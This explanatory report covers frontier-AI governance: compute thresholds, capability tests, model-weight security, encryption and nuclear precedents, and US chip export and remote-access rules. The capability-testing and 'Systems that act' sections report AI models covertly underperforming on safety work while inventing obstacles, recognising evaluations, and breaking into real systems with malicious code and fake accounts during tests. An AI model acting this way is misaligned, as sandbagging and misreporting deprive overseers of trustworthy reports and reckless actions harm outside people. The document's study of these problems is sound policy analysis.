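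The EU uses compute thresholds as starting points for classifying models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the European Commission first considered 10²² FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, then settled on 10²³. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, according to the Commission's guidelines (hosted by PPC Land, 2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can rebut this presumption with evidence about what the model can do. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

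The American threshold is ten times the European one, so Llama 3.1 would fall between them. The state laws use the American threshold to define a frontier model, their term for the most advanced class. Crossing it brings paperwork rather than a ban. New York's original act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In March 2026, the state removed that bar and the requirement for a yearly outside audit. Illinois requires outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

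Better algorithms steadily weaken any compute threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when a law passed would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later. After three years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

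Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning and checks it before answering. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as much on a million tokens of reasoning. Neither amount counts towards a training threshold. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that for some tasks a developer could cut training compute tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute on each run of the model.

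The hardest gap to close is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek collected about 800,000 sample answers, most of them from its large reasoning model R1, and trained several smaller open models on them. One with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Alibaba had trained its base model on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new samples added very little, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed the model.

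New York's original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of compute, but the amended act dropped that clause. All three states count the compute used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can't avoid coverage by splitting one large run into stages. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose in the EU if the larger one did, but this brings only the lighter set of duties.

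As developers' budgets grow, a fixed threshold also catches more ordinary models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had asked it to. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but let more of the efficient ones through. Either mistake is tolerable if the threshold only triggers a duty to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* justifies reporting as a way for the government to notice if dangerous capabilities emerge, and a rough threshold is good enough for that purpose, though it would be a much weaker basis for forbidding a training run.

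### Thresholds in tested capability

The alternative is to test what a model can do. The state laws already combine the two approaches. Compute and revenue determine which developers have to publish a safety framework, in which each developer describes how it handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They list several ways a model could cause this harm, including giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

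To apply such a threshold, testers set the model tasks that resemble part of the feared activity, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and score how many it completes. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given the model poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. Keeping the questions secret, as the US government does with one of its benchmarks, prevents developers from training on the answers but doesn't solve these testing problems.

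Unlike plutonium, which weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic has said that such suspicions make the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

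*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared how the company's GPT-6 Astra model handled matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10 per cent under the safety framing, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

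Neither result is a case of a model hiding a dangerous ability from a regulator. The British figure comes from tests of behaviour, and OpenAI linked the drop in its own study to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which in many of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. But if a law had set its limit at 15 per cent on those tasks, the same model would have exceeded the limit when the work was described one way and fallen below it when the work was described the other way.

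Testers can sometimes recover abilities that a model is hiding by retraining it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Retraining on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough. Because the researchers designed the way these models underperformed, the method may work less well on a model that learned to underperform on its own. It also requires deep access to the weights, which an outside inspector would have to negotiate.

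### Copies

Chip restrictions and model tests both lose much of their value as controls once a model's weights leave the developer's control. The simplest way this happens is publication, and nobody can recall the files afterwards. A government can still act against companies that host a published model or sell services based on it, but not against a copy on a private server. Supporters of open weights reply that having copies outside the developer's control lets outside researchers study a model, and lets hospitals or small firms use it without sending their data to anyone.

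Restricting who receives a model's weights has worked poorly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and people could then get them without Meta's approval.

Thieves can also try to steal weights that a company never meant to share. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to do so, from bribing staff to breaking into servers. Copying a terabyte of weights over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the operator caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at one megabyte per second, this takes more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. The cap interferes little with normal use because a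 model's answers are tiny compared with the model, but it doesn't stop theft by an employee who can reach the disks.

Distillation lets a competitor copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. The copy is imperfect because the competitor's model learns mostly what its trainers thought to ask about.

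Companies in several countries now publish capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in the United States. A government that stopped its own companies from publishing them would therefore not stop the supply. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public closed models by some months. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

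The lag behind the strongest models in existence is longer. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. No outsider can measure that gap. If a government restricts access to a closed model, the restriction will matter for roughly as long as the lag lasts. A few months is enough time for software companies to fix the flaws the model can find, if they get access first, but not enough to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen.

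### Encryption software in the 1990s

Governments have tried before to control something that anyone can copy. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AI is an information technology, and that analysts should study how states handled earlier information technologies before they look to nuclear weapons. The closest case is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until late 1996 the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and required a licence to export it.

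The rules relied on a numerical threshold, the length of the encryption key in bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. From 1992, companies could readily export software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. The government then allowed 56 bits for companies that promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. Guessing a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as guessing a 40-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did it in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build, so the exportable versions were by then too weak to protect a bank transfer.

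Strong encryption had spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Printed books were exempt from the rules, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a paper edition of a later version's source code and rebuilt the program legally. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

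American software companies complained that they were losing sales to these products while the controls protected nobody. Online commerce needed strong encryption everywhere, including in American browsers. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, holding that the licensing rules violated free speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the Clinton administration gave way and allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also let programmers post open source code if they notified the government.

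Some of the damage remained after the rules were relaxed. Many websites still supported the weak export versions for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The failure of the encryption rules is a good argument against relying on control of weights, because published weights resemble encryption software in most of the respects that mattered. They cross borders in minutes, foreign suppliers exist, legitimate users want them, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated. An American ban on publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge, although a court could treat a trillion numbers differently from source code that people can read. The encryption precedent is a poor argument against controlling chips, because nobody can train a frontier model without a very large number of them, whereas a competent programmer could write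 strong encryption on a home computer from a published description.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons with nuclear weapons nonetheless dominate the debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly pointed to the IAEA as a model. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a scheme, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips.

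In September 2026, Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy analyst, and Chris LaRoche criticized the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Minval carries in Russian. They concede that both technologies are powerful, dual-use and the object of a race, but argue that nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI. States built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies with commercial motives build AI faster than governments can regulate it. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, highlights the point that models can also be copied, transferred and adapted.

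Panda and LaRoche's less familiar argument is that the nuclear record is overrated. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and threats. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. Israeli air strikes destroyed programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. Panda and LaRoche attribute much of the absence of nuclear war to luck, above all in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

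Inspections alone don't explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the record of verification, because inspectors can detect a breach without being able to prevent one. An AI inspectorate could likewise detect breaches reliably and still fail to stop them if no powerful state were willing to act on its reports.

Other critics focus on how people use the technology. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is fundamentally different from nuclear technology because it is general-purpose. ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*), while nuclear reactors never spread that quickly. Rebecca Gibbons discusses the decision to release a model in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.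 An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that affects millions of people, though the harm comes later, from people who misuse the model. Nuclear policy has never involved releasing a powerful capability to the general public.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the analogy for a narrower purpose, agreements between armed forces. They chose the nuclear case because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks that both could accept. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They acknowledge that no comparable measurement exists for whether an AI system will cause harm.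 Researchers have methods for reading a model's internal workings, but experts don't yet agree on what the results prove. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that the technology may advance while diplomats are still negotiating, and suggest starting with information exchanges that impose no limits.

An article in IPG-Journal, a German magazine on international politics, defends AI arms control more broadly and blames its absence mainly on a lack of political will. Its example is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which agreed in 2018 to let British security officials examine its technology but was still shut out by many European countries. New START inspectors saw only samples of an arsenal, and states could similarly submit just their riskiest AI models for testing. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was also not always clear, and states established it through decades of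 work on treaties and export controls.

The British examination of Huawei's products is a weaker example than it looks. In 2019 its oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the products, because Huawei's engineering was too disorderly for examiners to be sure what was in the code. Technical doubts and political distrust reinforced each other. The sampling argument also assumes that inspectors know how many models there are. New START inspectors chose from a declared list of missiles that could be partly checked by satellite, but satellites can't count models stored on a disk.

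Panda takes a more practical line in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), written with James McKeon, which complains that AI researchers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects states to check that their civilian programmes are civilian. Arms control treaties let rival states check on each other under rules they have negotiated. A system for monitoring training runs in private data centres follows the IAEA model, while a deal between Washington and Beijing to limit the size of those runs follows the arms control model. Panda and McKeon agree with the German article that the main obstacles have been political, but they still want technical work to start before politicians ask for it. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments had settled how to verify limits on such tests.

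### Systems that act

During tests in 2026, AI agents took steps that no person had chosen. Neither side of this dispute had a nuclear precedent for this, because plutonium doesn't move unless someone moves it. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models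 had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, in a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

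Panda and LaRoche doubt that these events will produce lasting political pressure, because they did no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. The events matter more for choosing what to control. Vetting users would not have prevented the break-ins, since the people running the tests were authorised to be there. Export licences would not have helped either, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. The barrier between the test environment and the internet failed, and neither counting chips nor registering users would cover that.

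## Controlling the sale and rental of AI chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology, so its rules also cover chips that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian company installs. The rules dealt mainly with who bought the chips and where they went until 19 November 2026, when they began to cover who rents them as well.

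### What an exporter has to do

An American company that wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100s to a cloud company in Singapore first has to classify the chip, partly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

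Next the exporter looks at the destination and the buyer's owners. A company in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The exporter also checks the buyer against the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and asks what the chips are for. Many of the exporter's duties depend on what it knows about the end use and the end user, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

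If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments. For sales to China, officials start from a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which officials now judge case by case. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

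An exporter must keep its records of a sale for five years, whether or not the sale needed a licence, so that investigators can later reconstruct what the exporter knew.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers over the internet.

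BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North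 Korea. BIS calculates aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of all the chips involved, whether they are in one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system.

The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand later begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs permission, even if somebody else imported the chips. The data centre must also count capacity used by indirect customers towards the threshold, such as when a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm.

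Exporters rarely see who uses a data centre, so they have to ask its operator. National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the operator's know-your-customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the operator will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off.

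Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as the recommendations on a shopping site, are exempt. A video app could therefore keep renting chips to choose which clips to show, but not to generate new ones. Katten warns that the rule's introduction conflicts with this exemption by suggesting that these customers also need a licence after 90 days.

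The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals between approved companies. In the example above, the sale to Singapore would need a licence even if the buyer had no Chinese customers.

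### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 would be enough. The threshold is low compared with earlier policy. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. It let a company receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The new rule formally repealed the scheme, including its licence requirement for the weights of advanced models.

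The training that a cluster at the threshold could do is

760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

if the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed. In 90 days, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger runs would take much longer:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4½ months |
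| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1 year and 3 weeks |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Frontier threshold in three US states | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |

Developers could shorten these times by using 8-bit numbers for much of the work. An H100 can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because each number is half as long.

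The rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies in these countries to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The licence threshold is well below the number of chips needed to train the largest models. Reaching even 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take about 3,250 H100s, more than four times as many as a data centre may rent out without a licence.

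Controlling the sale and rental of chips is less effective against developers that use them efficiently. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 760 chips, that would take about five months. V3's performance surprised many American officials when it came out in December 2024, though the best models now take far more compute.

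The threshold also does little to limit the running of finished models. A customer just below it could rent 94 servers with eight H200s each, enough to run dozens of copies of a large model, and then rent the same amount again from an unconnected data centre. BIS would count the two data centres together if they were linked, and a training run spread over several sites needs a link. But if the sites have different owners and the customer moves the data between them itself, the owners may not know of each other's involvement.

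Law firms also describe the threshold differently. Katten and National Law Review write of capacity provided to "a company", while Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale write of "companies". A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms would exceed the threshold if it applies to their combined capacity, but not if it applies to each firm separately.

The rule does not appear to cover chips inside the United States. WilmerHale describes the licence requirement as applying to hardware sent to a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would not trigger it. The rule also does not affect chips already smuggled into China or chips that Chinese companies make.

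### Is renting out a chip an export?

For most of the history of cloud computing, the US government did not treat selling computing capacity as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that the seller did not send the user any goods, software or technology. Opinions in 2011 and 2014 took a similar approach to cloud services, and companies relied on them when they built data centres for foreign customers.

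The rules on renting chips became less clear as export controls tightened. In October 2023, BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent. In May 2025, BIS advised that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag requires the exporter to make further enquiries but does not itself prohibit the export.

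BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals, and that an exporter has needed a licence since then if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about past deals "contestable", and a company that followed the earlier advice could reasonably complain.

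The legal argument for the new rule rests on BIS's licensing of chip exports, since BIS does not directly license the rental of computing power. BIS treats a later change from a permitted to a forbidden use of the chips as a "transfer (in-country)". Export regulations have long defined such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, which supports BIS. But when a data centre signs a new customer, the chip's owner and location stay the same, and under the older advice the customer did not receive an item at all.

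BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power to control access to American technology through cloud services. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale argues that BIS's support for the bill makes it harder to say that the agency already had this power. Suing over the rule would be difficult, because the 2018 law on export controls exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal rules. Congress may settle the matter first, since another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also contains provisions on remote access.

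### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis more recently put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer, more powerful chips.

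Direct evidence covers a much smaller amount. C4ADS, a Washington research group, examined trade from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of restricted chips moving along Southeast Asian routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth had reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The gap is unsurprising because smugglers try to keep their shipments out of the records C4ADS searched. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

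In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty to smuggling over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in a much larger case. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). About $510 million worth allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, while replica servers took their place during inspections. No court has ruled on these claims yet. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated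 By US Agencies In 2024*.

If the allegation about the replicas is true, inspectors need to confirm chips' identities rather than just count boxes, though they would only have to check a small sample. Suppose a buyer of 10,000 chips has sent 500 of them to China. By the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use, checking 46 chips chosen at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

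### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows why smuggling and renting are hard to tell apart. It began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. It bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Many lawyers would have considered the rental legal at the time if the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, but sending any of them to China would have been smuggling.

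MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, but it has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company counted all the chips.

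Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, when it also listed six other companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba said that its subsidiary had never diverted chips. By the time of the listing, the Megaspeed case had become a political scandal, because Huang had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless.

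The listing came more than two years after the investigation began. Nvidia's ban had limited the damage since June 2025, but it did not affect the equipment Megaspeed already had. The case also shows how much BIS depends on other governments. It needed Singaporean officers for its visit, and Malaysia has promised to tell its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

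### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors could locate many chips without visiting them. Some recent Nvidia chips contain a secret cryptographic key with which they can prove their identity. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance to the chip is at most

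*d* = 200 km × *t* / 2

where *t* is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 26 milliseconds.

The method works because no answer can travel faster than light. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer. Microwave links are faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would assume a speed of 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the limit in the example to 600 kilometres.

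In practice, cables take detours and busy networks add delays, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer reduces the error. The result often identifies the country a chip is in, but not near a border. Nanning, in southern China, is about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, while Ho Chi Minh City is more than 1,100 kilometres away. A test from a single server in Hanoi could therefore make a chip smuggled to Nanning appear closer than one that had stayed in Ho Chi Minh City. Inspectors would need servers in several places.

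A skilled smuggler could try to extract the key from a chip and answer the location check from a computer in the permitted country. This would be difficult and would have to be repeated for every chip, but the rewards could be large. An easier way to cheat is to disconnect the chip. If the law requires chips to report regularly, a missed report is a reason to inspect, much like a broken seal in a nuclear store, but under a voluntary scheme it isn't evidence of cheating. The timing test also can't show who is using a chip. Every server that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba could have passed as long as it stayed in Malaysia, so location checks must be combined with checks on customers. Finding out what the chips are computing is even harder.

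### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on the location of exported chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version of it. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some requirements, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

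As of early December 2026, the act is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. The act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion for advanced chips sent abroad. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. The bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, for at least 18 months.

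Congress is also considering rewards for informants. Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, people whose information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Weapons inspectors relied heavily on defectors and intelligence tips, and an employee who has seen servers leave a warehouse could be just as useful.

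Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install, sends Nvidia data on each chip's condition. According to TechInformed, the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can be used to estimate a chip's location. Nvidia describes the software as read-only and publishes its code. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. This check isn't available on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

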